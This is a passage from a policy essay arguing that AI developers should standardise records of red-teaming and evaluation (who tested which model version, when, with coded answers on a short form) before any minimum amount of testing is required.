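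The objection that methods keep changing applies less to a standard that records basic facts than to one that prescribes techniques. The Frascati definition of R&D has stayed essentially the same for more than 50 years, although research has changed enormously, because it describes the purpose of R&D, not its methods. It will still make sense to record who ran a test, on which version and when, even if programs do most of the attacking. The codes for the kind and amount of testing would need revising, and collecting both old and new codes for a year would keep the series comparable.

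Harrow already does the minimum, and a yes-or-no question lets it look the same as Fenwick. With coded answers, readers could see the difference. Specific questions also make empty answers harder to give. McCaslin and colleagues chose questions such as what experience the test's question-writers had, and avoided asking whether a report describes how a test was developed, which almost any sentence would satisfy.

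A developer that keeps records might complete a short form, with nine answers about a finished test, in a few minutes. A full STREAM report on every benchmark would take much longer and makes more sense for the most capable models. The number of completed forms would also give a simple measure of adoption, provided that someone kept a list of the releases that should have had one.

The case for waiting is much stronger for a required amount of testing. If a standard required 500 hours of red-teaming per model, developers would have a reason to fill 500 hours whether or not the last 300 found anything, and a company with a good automated attacker might miss that target while finding more weaknesses. Nobody has yet shown how many hours, testers or attempts are enough for a given risk. Comparable records of what testers did and found would help to answer that, which is a good reason to standardise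 the records before setting a minimum.
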